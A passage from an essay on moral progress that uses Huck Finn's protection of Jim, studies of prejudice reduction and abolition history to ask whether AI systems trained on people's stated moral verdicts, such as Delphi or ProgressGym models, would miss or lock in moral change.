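Bennett admits that he can't document Owen's change of conscience in detail, and the example supports less than he suggests. Owen returned to the front and died in action in November 1918, so whatever he had come to believe did not stop him from fighting. In the poem, Owen rejects only the idea that such deaths are sweet and fitting. Someone could agree and still think a particular war necessary. Bennett's refusal to give his sympathies a "blank cheque" allows for this, since his Second World War soldier could stop believing talk about glory and still fight.

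Some experimental evidence suggests that a reaction to one case can weaken a principle. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May describe a 2015 study by Horne, Powell and Hummel. Participants tended to agree strongly that when lives are at stake, one should do whatever saves the most. They became less confident in this principle after reading about a surgeon who kills one person and uses his organs to save five, although nobody had given them an argument against the principle. But the study doesn't show that pity for the victim changed their minds, since they could simply have judged the killing wrong.

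Bennett also needs a way to tell an improved principle from one that has merely changed. He says he is sure his own morality could change in ways he would later be glad of. But people who get rid of their pity may be glad of that too. In another poem, Owen calls soldiers "happy" if they have managed to go numb, and Bennett agrees with him that they have lost something, though the soldiers themselves might not think so. A better test would be how the change came about, and especially whether the person had learned more about those his principle affects.

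### Clarke's case for deliberation

Clarke draws a different lesson from Huck's decision to stop thinking about right and wrong. He thinks people who do not consciously deliberate about their moral assumptions have almost no chance of finding out that those assumptions are mistaken.

Clarke argues that even a poorly educated boy in a slave state could be expected to question slavery. In his view, Huck only had to consider that his town might be wrong, and he already knew that abolitionists thought so. Huck could have paid attention to whether other Black people also failed to match what he had heard about them, or taken a short boat trip to Illinois and asked the abolitionists for their reasons. Clarke also cites research showing that adolescents regularly reflect on moral questions. He thinks it would be unreasonable to condemn Huck for failing to realize that slavery is wrong, but fair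 to fault him for never raising the question.

Clarke presents deliberation as an alternative to Bennett's lesson, but checking a principle against one's sympathies is a kind of deliberation. They disagree more about how much the feeling contributes. Clarke is right that Huck's sympathy changed what he did without changing his rule. But Huck deliberates a good deal in the canoe and over the letter, and this nearly leads him to betray Jim because he applies the rule without questioning it. Deliberation can help only if something makes him doubt the rule, and on the raft that is most likely to be his feeling for Jim.

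That feeling may also explain why Huck stops thinking. Clarke uses the psychologist Leon Festinger's idea of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they believe. They can relieve it by changing either one. For most of the journey Huck can do neither, because he won't hand Jim over and won't doubt slavery. When he decides near the end that Jim is "white inside", he can justify helping Jim and still believe that other Black people should be slaves. If the discomfort had lasted, it might have led him to a better answer.

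### Treating like cases alike

Huck's remark blocks what Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call consistency reasoning, which they consider a major source of moral progress. It starts when a person judges two cases differently even though, by his own standards, they are alike in every morally relevant way. Once he notices this, he can live with the inconsistency or revise whichever judgment he finds harder to defend. He doesn't need a general principle to do this.

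Kumar and May describe someone who hates cruelty to dogs but eats pork from factory farms. A friend asks him what the difference is. He says that dogs are intelligent, and she tells him a story about how intelligent pigs are. If he runs out of differences, he may give up the pork. Parents do something similar when they ask a child who has taken another child's toy how she would like it if he took hers. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on moral reasoning also mentions this sort of reasoning as a way of coping when a quick emotional reaction and a slower judgment disagree.

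Kumar and May think such reasoning helped to change attitudes to gay people. Many straight people discovered that a friend or relative they already admired was gay. They saw nothing wrong with this person and concluded that nothing was wrong with gay strangers either. In research that Kumar and May cite, anti-gay bias fell by 33% in about a decade. They point out that gay people live in every kind of family and that others often can't tell who is gay, so someone may admire a person before learning that the person is gay. By contrast, Black and white Americans often live apart, and a white person usually knows someone's race before knowing anything else about them.

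Huck could apply the method by comparing Jim with the five runaways whom the men in the skiff are hunting. He can't bear to hand Jim over but thinks people should hand over the others. If he saw no relevant difference, he could conclude that nobody should return any of them. But he could also conclude that he should return Jim, and he resolves the inconsistency this way when he writes to Miss Watson. The demand to treat like cases alike doesn't determine which judgment he should revise. He would revise the one he finds easier to give up, and in a slave state most people would give up the feeling.

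He can also deny that the cases are alike. Kumar and May acknowledge that people sometimes block consistency reasoning by making exceptions, "usually on spurious grounds." Huck makes such an exception for Jim. Clarke gives another example from Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing*, in which a racist white character decides that the Black celebrities he admires are "more than black." If people can always invent a difference, consistency reasoning will work best on those who have already begun to doubt that the difference matters.

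It is uncertain how often reasoning about consistency changes anyone's mind. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), Rehren and Blunden find only three papers that Campbell and Kumar cite as evidence that it does. All three are about trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to kill one person to save five. In one of them, participants who had first considered pushing a man to his death rated diverting the trolley, a milder act, about half a point differently on a seven-point scale. Campbell and Kumar infer that the participants were trying to be consistent, but Rehren and Blunden point out that other researchers explain such effects differently. They also note that half a point is small compared with going from accepting slavery to rejecting it.

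Small changes could add up to a large one, but only if they last. If each bout of reasoning permanently moves someone half a point on the seven-point scale, eight bouts will take him from 6 to 2. But if half of his total change fades before the next bout, he will be 0.5 points from where he started after the first bout, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and he will never get more than one point away. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that shows how long such changes last, or how often people reason this way in everyday life.

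### From one person to a whole group

A person might also come to think better of a group without any such reasoning, just by getting to know some of its members. Many studies have found that people who have more contact with another group are less prejudiced against it. Rehren and Blunden report that contact seems to work mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by teaching people facts about the group. This counts somewhat against Clarke's view and against Campbell and Kumar's, because it suggests that feelings can change people's views of a group without much deliberation. But people who are already becoming less prejudiced may also seek out more contact, so the correlation alone doesn't show which comes first.

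Salma Mousa avoided this problem in a field experiment published in 2020. She randomly assigned Iraqi Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes to amateur football teams that were either all Christian or partly Muslim. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims did not change consistently.

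These players did better than Huck in one way, since they showed goodwill to Muslims who were not their teammates, though rarely outside football. In the experiments by Batson and colleagues, people who felt empathy for one homeless man also said kinder things about homeless people in general, but that is easier than going to a restaurant in a city one has fled.

### Conversations on the doorstep

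The Iraqi players had to draw their own conclusions from playing together. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a method in which someone helps people draw such conclusions. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016) reports their experiment in Miami, where 56 canvassers went to the homes of 501 voters. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked some voters to talk about a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether transgender people might have had similar experiences. Canvassers talked to the other voters about recycling.

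On a scale from 0 to 100, the voters who had discussed prejudice felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people than the others did. This difference was larger than the improvement in Americans' feelings towards gay people between 1998 and 2012, and it lasted for at least three months. The conversations also increased support for an anti-discrimination law, even after voters had heard arguments against it.

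Canvassers who were not transgender also had this effect, so simply meeting a member of the group does not explain it. The voters compared their own experience with someone else's, which is close to consistency reasoning, though they were remembering something painful rather than examining a pair of hypothetical cases. The method may have worked where abstract arguments often don't because the comparison gave each voter a reason to care whose force he already felt.

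In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman describe three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, about unauthorized immigrants, conversations that contained only arguments had no detectable effect on voters' attitudes. When canvassers used the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging what the voters said, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted at least four months. In the other two experiments, about transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

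These effects are small. If attitudes follow a normal distribution, 0.08 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to just above the 53rd percentile. The Miami effect was much larger, but it came from far fewer voters, so the later figures are probably a better guide to the usual effect of such conversations. It is still remarkable that one short talk with a stranger had any effect four months later.

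The first of these experiments shows that stories added something to arguments. It doesn't show that stories would have worked alone, since the successful conversations contained both. It also doesn't show that the voters sympathized more and changed their views for that reason, because people also listen better to someone who isn't judging them. Kumar and May make this point about Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for its hatred of gay people, after years of argument on Twitter. She says she could take in the objections only because the people making them were friendly, but also that she might never have changed her mind without the objections.

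### How people came to reject slavery

The history makes it unlikely that sympathy alone turned whole societies against slavery, though no experiment can show what did. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in many slaveholding civilisations questioned slavery, yet nobody built a lasting moral campaign against it until the British movement of the eighteenth century. People in all of those civilisations had presumably pitied slaves. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown connects the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created the conditions for a small group to form in the late 1780s and commit itself to ending Britain's slave trade.

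The campaigners gave people a way to act on their feelings. When the Senate of Cambridge University petitioned Parliament against slavery in 1823, it called slavery contrary to "the feelings of Humanity" as well as to justice, sound policy and Christianity. Someone who signed such a petition went from feeling sorry for slaves to publicly accepting a claim about all of them. His neighbours could see that he had signed, and by the 1830s about a fifth of British people over fifteen had done the same. Kumar and May would count this as "social proof", their term for treating what other people do as evidence of what one should do. In Huck's town, social proof worked in favour of slavery.

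Arguments alone did not reliably change people's minds about slavery. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister in South Carolina who owned slaves and edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read a textbook chapter which argued that slavery violates people's right to personal liberty. It shook him because he found he could not answer it without giving up his republican principles. Brisbane is almost the opposite of Huck, because an argument disturbed him before any feeling for a particular slave did. But he went on justifying slavery for some time before he became an abolitionist.

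Brisbane's change of heart was unusual. Anderson (2015) concludes in her study of American abolition that traditional moral arguments, including the Golden Rule, largely failed to overcome biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. A slaveholder could agree to treat others as he would want to be treated and still keep slaves, reasoning that if he were a slave, he would want a kind master.

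Former slaves were in a much better position to answer him. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, could say openly what the enslaved people in Twain's Hannibal had kept to themselves. He described Sophia Auld, who had never owned a slave before he came to her. As Current (2022) recounts, she was kind at first but slowly became harsh and angry. If owning people could do this to her, slaves could not rely on finding a kind master. Douglass also wrote that when he was nine, his owner's heirs had him and twenty-eight others lined up and valued like livestock. A white reader who felt sorry for beaten slaves might never have thought of this as an injury.

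Defenders of slavery also appealed to sympathy. *Slavery Consistent with Christianity*, a lecture published in 1840, argues that Northerners lived too far away to know the slaveholders and so pitied only the slaves. It claims that if they saw slavery, they would divide their sympathy between slaves and masters or find little cause for it. But Douglass had seen slavery more closely than the lecturer or his Northern opponents, and he did not conclude that the masters deserved an equal share of pity.

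As well as testifying, enslaved people revolted in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832, which prompted colonists there to persecute the missionaries they blamed for the revolt. Haigh (2020) concludes that news of this persecution, and the missionaries' speaking tour of Britain, did much to bring evangelicals into the final campaign, which led to the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. Some of these evangelicals may have felt most strongly for the missionaries, who shared their faith and could speak to them in person. If so, their sympathy was as partial as Huck's, but it served a campaign whose demand was already general.

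Anderson thinks such events are part of how societies work out what is right. In a 2018 interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she describes this process as moral inquiry, which can include action as well as debate, much as science includes experiments. In a 2013 lecture, *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, she asks how we can know that people learned something when they turned against slavery, without assuming that our present view is correct. She answers that a new belief deserves more trust if people reached it by methods that correct for bias, and above all if everyone it affects had a say.

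This is a better test than Bennett's gladness, because people who have talked themselves out of their pity would not pass it just by approving of the result. But participation should not be a requirement. Infants and animals can't take part in any inquiry about how to treat them, and people have still improved some of the rules that protect them.

Nigel Pleasants argues that abolition also depended partly on wage labour being available as an alternative to slavery. Kumar and May reply that this is compatible with moral reasoning having played a part, since people often reject an argument because they can't see how else to live. A planter who believed that nobody would cut sugar cane unless forced to had an excuse for ignoring what he felt.

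After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to find out whether free labour would work and what it meant. Anderson argues that freed people did much to settle its meaning by contesting the terms on which others wanted them to work. People who agreed that slavery was wrong could still disagree about whether a labourer was free if the law punished him for leaving his employer. Clarke thinks many well-meaning white Americans of the time never considered such questions about the Black Codes, the laws Southern states passed in the late 1860s to keep Black people unequal and exploitable.

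## Whether a system that learns stated moral views would miss this

Engineers train some AI systems to reproduce the moral judgments people state. Such a system could miss the kind of moral progress Huck shows, because he protects Jim without ever stating a better view about slavery.

The argument runs as follows:

1. The system gives whatever moral verdict most people state.
2. Where a bad morality prevails, most people state the wrong verdict.
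3. People's feelings and conduct begin to improve before their stated moral views do.
4. So the system gives the wrong verdict, and nothing it learns from shows that people have begun to improve.

The first two premises are enough to show that the system gets the answer wrong. The third adds that better evidence existed and the system did not receive it. This premise fits Huck well, but it is not true of everyone. For the slaveholding minister William Henry Brisbane, an argument came first.

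### Learning from crowd verdicts

Few systems fit the first premise as closely as Delphi, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million moral judgments by paid online workers. A user types in a situation, and Delphi returns a verdict. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

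Jiang and colleagues take their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgments about particular cases and looking for patterns in them. Pooling judgments reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it preserves a prejudice that nearly everyone shares. Rawls later argued that the judgments should also be corrected using general principles of justice. Jiang and colleagues accept this, and call shared prejudice a crucial limitation of learning from crowds.

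In the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples not used in its training. GPT-4, released in 2023, agreed on 79.5%. The comparison includes no later models, so it doesn't show how well 2026 models would do.

These figures measure agreement with the crowdworkers, not whether the crowdworkers are right. Suppose someone had compiled a Norm Bank in Huck's town, and 95% of its judgments about runaways favoured returning them. A program that always answered "turn him in" would have agreed with 95% of those judgments.

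Jiang and colleagues intend Delphi as a description of people's moral judgments, and call it "a neural snapshot of its training data." A description of Huck's town as approving of slavery would be accurate, and would do harm only if someone used it as advice. But people do ask such systems for verdicts, and Delphi's online demonstration received more than four million queries.

### Arriving late, or keeping others from arriving

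A system that gives the wrong verdict today might give the right one later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 950 of 1,000 townspeople say runaways must be turned in, and that 10 of them change their minds each year. After 46 years, fewer than half will still say so. The system's verdict will never change if engineers never retrain it, but if they retrain it every five years on what people then say, its verdict will change by the 51st year at the latest.

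Now suppose the townspeople consult the system, and each year it persuades 6 of the 10 doubters to keep their old view. Only 4 people a year then change their minds, and the majority for returning runaways lasts 113 years. If the system persuades all 10, the majority lasts forever, and retraining cannot help because the townspeople never say anything new for the system to learn.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, call this entrenchment of mistaken values "value lock-in." They cite a study in which writing with the help of an opinionated language model changed people's views. That makes some influence plausible, but changing someone's opinion during a writing task is a much smaller effect than stopping a society from revising its values.

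A system whose moral views are only a few years behind most people's may do less harm. But it would be no use to someone in Huck's position, who needs help before most people have changed their minds. If Huck had asked such a system about his sick feeling, it would probably have told him to turn Jim in, which he already believed he should do.

### A town of 1,000 people

The obvious remedy is to let the system learn from what people do as well as what they say. Suppose again that 950 of 1,000 townspeople say a fugitive must be turned in, but 100 of those 950 could not turn one in face to face.

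| What they say | What they would do face to face | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Turn him in | Turn him in | 850 |
| Turn him in | Let him go | 100 |
| Let him go | Let him go | 50 |
| Let him go | Turn him in | 0 |

A system that learned only from statements would find 95% in favour of betrayal, and one that learned only from conduct would find 85%. Any mixture of the two would give a figure in between, so adding conduct would reduce the majority without changing the system's verdict.

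All 100 people who act against their stated view say the fugitive should be turned in, but don't turn him in. This pattern is informative because if the townspeople were simply unreliable, some of the 50 who say he should go free would turn him in. About 10.5% of the others act against their stated view, and at that rate about five of the 50 would too. The chance that none of them would is only about 0.4%.

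Fear of the law and greed do not explain the pattern either. In *Can Literature Come to the Rescue When History Is Under Siege?*, Fishkin (2026) notes that people in Twain's Missouri risked severe punishment for helping runaways and could earn rewards of thousands of dollars for catching them. Both gave the townspeople reasons to turn the fugitive in, but 100 of them would let him go.

Even so, a one-sided gap between what people say and what they do does not show that their conduct reflects moral insight. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 parents say a sick child must have a painful treatment, but 100 of the 950 cannot bring themselves to hold the child still. The table would look the same, but the stated view would be right. A system that sided with conduct whenever it found such a gap would be right about the fugitive but would wrongly oppose the child's treatment, so it needs some way to tell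 insight from weakness.

Researchers could look for what makes the gap larger or smaller. If most of the 100 could denounce the fugitive in a letter, they might only dislike confrontation. Huck writes his letter but can't send it, so his reluctance is more than embarrassment in front of Jim. But if people did send one, their behavior would be hard to interpret, because a letter spares the writer both an awkward scene and the sight of the person he is harming.

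Another approach is to ask where a belief or feeling comes from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns he once took a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true, but he no longer has good grounds for it. The townspeople's belief about runaways is open to the same doubt, since children there would have learned it whether or not it was true.

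This approach may undermine sympathy as well. Dale and Saad mainly discuss arguments that natural selection shaped human values without regard to moral truth. If those arguments work, they could count against Huck's attachment to Jim as much as his neighbours' example counts against his principles. Dale and Saad also cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who think that such arguments undermine egoistic values but not universal benevolence. That view would support concern for all slaves, but it is less clear that it supports Huck's concern for Jim in particular.

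The system would also have to find out what people did, which people have reasons to hide. Huck tricks the slave hunters into believing that his father has smallpox, so any records they kept would have reported a case of illness. Someone who turns in a fugitive, by contrast, comes forward to claim the reward. Data about conduct in Huck's town would therefore probably leave out many people who acted better than their stated views.

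### Feelings that people write down

One objection to the argument is that people write about their feelings too. Twain describes Huck's in detail, and large language models learn from novels, diaries and letters as well as from moral verdicts. A system that learns from text may therefore get evidence of sympathy without observing anyone's conduct.

LaCroix (2024) gives this objection some support in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*. He argues that an AI system cannot robustly share people's values unless it can communicate with them in language, partly because language conveys much more about what others think, feel and want than their behaviour or gestures do. This fits the scene on the river, where the men in the skiff watch everything Huck does and misunderstand it completely, while readers know from his narration that he tried to tell the truth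 and could not.

But a system can receive a text and still not learn the right lesson from it, because what it learns depends on what its designers train it to predict. The Norm Bank's largest source was a data set called Social Chemistry, which contains situations taken from places where people write about their troubles, including a newspaper advice column and an online forum for confessions. Crowdworkers wrote moral judgments about actions in those situations, and Delphi learned to predict the judgments.

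If Huck had posted a confession about his lie, the situation given to Delphi could have included his sick feeling. But the answer Delphi had to learn would have been a crowdworker's verdict, and a crowdworker in Huck's town would probably have said that it is wrong to help steal a woman's property.

Huck's verdict would not have helped such a system, since he says he did wrong. Twain expects his readers to see that Huck is mistaken. A modern language model could probably identify the mistake too, because it was trained on writing by many people who discuss the novel and condemn slavery. But Twain published the book nearly twenty years after the United States abolished slavery, so a model that learned from the novel and its admirers would have learned about slavery from people who had already changed their minds.

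Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose giving feelings and experience a larger part in training. Developers now usually train a model on a huge mixture of texts before they try to give it particular values. Aydin and colleagues suggest rewriting those texts as the experiences of a single narrator, who reads books, talks to teachers and relatives, and reflects on what happens. They hope the model would absorb values from the story, as children can become decent without being able to recite the rules they follow.

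This is an attractive description of how Huck learned to trust Jim, but Aydin and colleagues report no experiments. Their proposal also concerns how deeply a model absorbs values, and leaves open which values it should have. They suggest that an existing model could rewrite the texts and so pass on its own values. One of their examples is a kind grandfather who teaches the narrator to be kind, but in Huck's town such a grandfather might also have taught him that abolitionists were thieves.

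### Whose verdicts the system collects

A stronger objection is that many people stated the right view in Huck's time. Jim says plainly that he wants to be free, and that he will buy his children or have someone steal them. If nobody asked him or other enslaved people for their verdicts, the problem is whom the system learned from, not that it learned from stated views.

This is a good objection to the second premise. When Twain wrote, in a passage Fishkin quotes, that "the whole community was agreed" about the sacredness of slave property, he left out the enslaved people. They were not allowed to learn to read or write, and could receive up to 39 lashes for insulting a white person, but some of their testimony survives. Emma Knight, who had been enslaved in Missouri, recalled that her father's owner sold him to get money to buy something for the house. William Wells Brown, also formerly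 enslaved there, published an account of his life in 1847, while slavery was still legal in the state.

Knight and Brown could have told a system that learned from them what slavery did to people and that it was wrong, so it would not have had to infer anything from Huck's hesitation. It would also have learned facts that a sympathetic white person might miss, such as how it felt to know that an owner could sell a parent at any time.

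Counting everyone might not have changed the majority verdict. Suppose the town also has 300 enslaved people, who all say that a fugitive should go free. Then 950 of 1,300 people, or 73%, still say he should be turned in. It would take more than 900 enslaved people, along with the 50 dissenters, to outvote them. If the system counted each of the 300 four times because they had more at stake, they and the dissenters would win by 1,250 to 950. But slaveholders would say that they had a great deal at stake too. To choose the weights, the designers would need a view on whose losses mattered more, which is part of what the town disagrees about.

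A system can learn more from testimony if it treats it as evidence and not just as votes. Knight's account of her father would show what slavery was like even if nobody else in the town had mentioned it. A system that only counts verdicts would treat her account as just one more vote against slavery.

Delphi also raised the question of whose views a system collects. Soon after its release, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) pointed out that Jiang and colleagues had given no evidence for their claim to draw on people of all ages, sexes and cultures. It also pointed out that the Norm Bank's sources all relied to some degree on Reddit. In the journal version of their own paper, Jiang and colleagues report that the judgments came primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

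For an improved version called Delphi+, Jiang and colleagues asked at least three people to check each of about 78,000 verdicts that users had requested, many of them about race, gender or religion. When the annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the different answers in the training data. In Huck's town, this method would have preserved the views of the 50 dissenters, but it would not have shown that the 100 people who agreed with the majority could not act on that view.

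### Verdicts about cases

One could also object that people's judgments about particular cases are often better than the principles they would apply to them. Someone who says that runaways must be turned in might judge differently if the runaway were a man who stood his watch for him every night. Delphi learns from judgments about cases, so it might learn such exceptions before anyone formulated a better principle.

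Delphi's verdicts vary with details, as the bear examples show. Such details can matter both to a utilitarian and to someone who believes in strict duties, so it is not obvious which general view the verdicts reflect. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) therefore tested which moral theory Delphi's answers fit best, rather than how often they agreed with people's judgments.

But Huck gives the wrong verdict even about his own case, just after saving Jim from capture. Learning from cases would help only if some of his neighbours were willing to say that Jim should go free. If they felt as Huck did but gave the same verdict, a system would learn nothing from the details of the case.

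ETHICS, one of the smaller sources for the Norm Bank, by design leaves out divisive questions such as capital punishment and mercy killing. This makes sense if the aim is reliable answers, but questions on which people are changing their minds are likely to be divisive for a while, so they would tend to be left out too. A dataset compiled this way would have omitted the question of runaways in a town that was evenly split on it, but might well have included it with the wrong answer in Huck's town, where 95% agreed.

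Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi's answers also depended on whether a statement was about how things are or how they should be. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property." Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. When the statements were reworded to say that people *should* have these rights, it disagreed with only 0.2%. For groups defined by wealth or social class, disagreement fell from 6.1% to 1.2%.

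Delphi therefore seems to have learned something about the crowdworkers' ideals from their judgments, as well as about the world they live in. Asking about ideals could bring out the better view in a society whose institutions are worse than its principles. It would not have helped in Huck's town, where people believed that slaves were, and should be, property.

### Preferences and written principles

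Developers of large language models usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preferences without a separate scoring model.

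These comparisons record a choice, not a principle, so an annotator's sympathy could affect them. An annotator in Huck's town might prefer the gentler of two replies to a boy who is hiding a friend. But she is choosing an answer for someone else to read, and may choose the one she thinks is correct. If Huck had been the annotator, he might have picked the reply that told the boy to turn his friend in, and then felt sick about it. The data would contain only his choice, so they would be the same if he had chosen without hesitation or regret.

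A developer could instead aim for what people would prefer if they had full information and reasoned consistently. Dale and Saad list this as a possible target for AI systems, alongside people's actual preferences, the results of procedures such as a referendum, and moral standards like compassion. They warn that humanity's moral record is so bad that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. But idealized preferences are much harder to observe than actual ones. A system would have to work out whether a better-informed Huck would give up his principle or his sympathy, since giving up either could make him consistent.

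Some developers also give their models written principles. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to adjust moral principles and intuitions in light of each other. This is close to what Rawls recommended in his later work and to what Bennett thought Huck should have done. Anthropic also asks Claude to keep a strong default toward conventional behavior, even where its moral reasoning leads to unusual conclusions.

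Telling a model to take intuitions seriously could help it make better use of what it has learned about people's feelings, but would give it no new evidence about them. A model that had learned only from Huck's neighbours could check their principles against their intuitions, but on slavery the two mostly agreed. Advice to act conventionally would also have favoured returning Jim, if the convention was the town's. Such caution is still reasonable, because a model that follows an unusual intuition may be making a mistake, and the people affected may be unable to correct it.

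### Nine centuries of text

A system might learn from how stated views change over time. Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym to test methods of doing this. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and laws. They retrained two versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on the text from each century, which produced 18 models to represent the people of nine centuries.

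Qiu and colleagues measure a model's values with 5,104 questions. One asks whether it is more important to be a team player than to express oneself. Another describes a student who has missed an assignment and could invent a family tragedy as an excuse. They summarize the answers as scores on 19 scales and compare two models by how similar their scores are.

The researchers set an AI system three tasks. In each of them it moves forward one century at a time, and learns which of two answers the model of that century prefers:

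- **Follow:** the system should match the values of the current century.
- **Predict:** it should also match the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** its answers influence the model that stands in for people, and the score depends on how closely that model's values come to resemble those of later centuries.

The simplest method is to adopt the preferences of the current century. The others extend the trend from earlier centuries, either in a straight line to the next century or along a curve to the one after that. These are the scores when the researchers used DPO and built on the system from the century before:

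| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt current preferences | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extend the trend in a straight line | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Extend the trend along a curve | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Adopting current preferences did slightly better on the prediction task than the methods that made predictions. But the training technique can reverse this order. With RLHF, the best score for extending the trend along a curve was 29.5, compared with 23.3 for adopting current preferences. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

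The task in which the system and the people influence each other is the most relevant to lock-in. Extending the trend along a curve raised the score from 36.7 to 39.0, which suggests that looking ahead could reduce the harm. But with RLHF, adopting current preferences scored 38.6, almost as high. The researchers also report no score for a simulated society without an AI system, so it is unclear how much the system held back moral change.

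The models also may not represent people of the past well. They all began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models are limited in how well they reflect historical trends in values. Models from all nine centuries gave similar answers to some basic moral questions. These parts of morality may have changed little, as the researchers suggest, or retraining may not have removed what Llama 3 had already learned.

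The kinds of text in the collection also matter. Legal documents make up more than two-thirds of it by length, according to the researchers. Court records can contain testimony about what people did and felt, but laws and rulings mostly state what people had to do. The researchers also measure what the models learn by the answers the models prefer on a questionnaire. Even if a model of the nineteenth century had learned about people like Huck, it would be scored on its stated views.

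Qiu and colleagues say that simply following people's values tends to reinforce the status quo, so they added the prediction task. They also try not to assume which direction is progress. But the prediction score rewards resemblance to later centuries, whether or not those centuries were better, and history has sometimes moved backwards. Fishkin describes how white Southerners restored conditions close to slavery after the federal government stopped protecting Black people's rights in the 1870s. A system that had predicted this correctly would still have been a bad moral guide.

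A more basic weakness of extending a trend is that the trend must already exist. ProgressGym records each preference as +1 or −1, depending on which of two answers the model prefers. Suppose +1 means that a runaway should be turned in. If the answer was +1 in every century so far, any straight line or curve through those points predicts +1 for the next century. If it was +1 in one century and −1 in the next, a straight line predicts −3 for the century after that, which the researchers treat as a stronger preference for letting him go. The method can therefore speed up a change that people have already stated, but it cannot anticipate the first change.

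A finer record of statements would help in some cases. Recording only +1 or −1 hides a fall in support from 95% to 55%, and a system that received the percentages could extend the decline. But it would still miss a change in conduct alone. Suppose that over three generations the share of townspeople who say runaways must be turned in stays at 95%, while the share who would actually do it falls from 95% to 90%, then 85%. The trend in statements predicts no change, even though, if the trend in conduct continued, fewer than half the town would turn anyone in after eight more generations. The same figures could come from a town that was getting worse at keeping a good rule, so the system would still have to find out why people weren't following the rule they stated.
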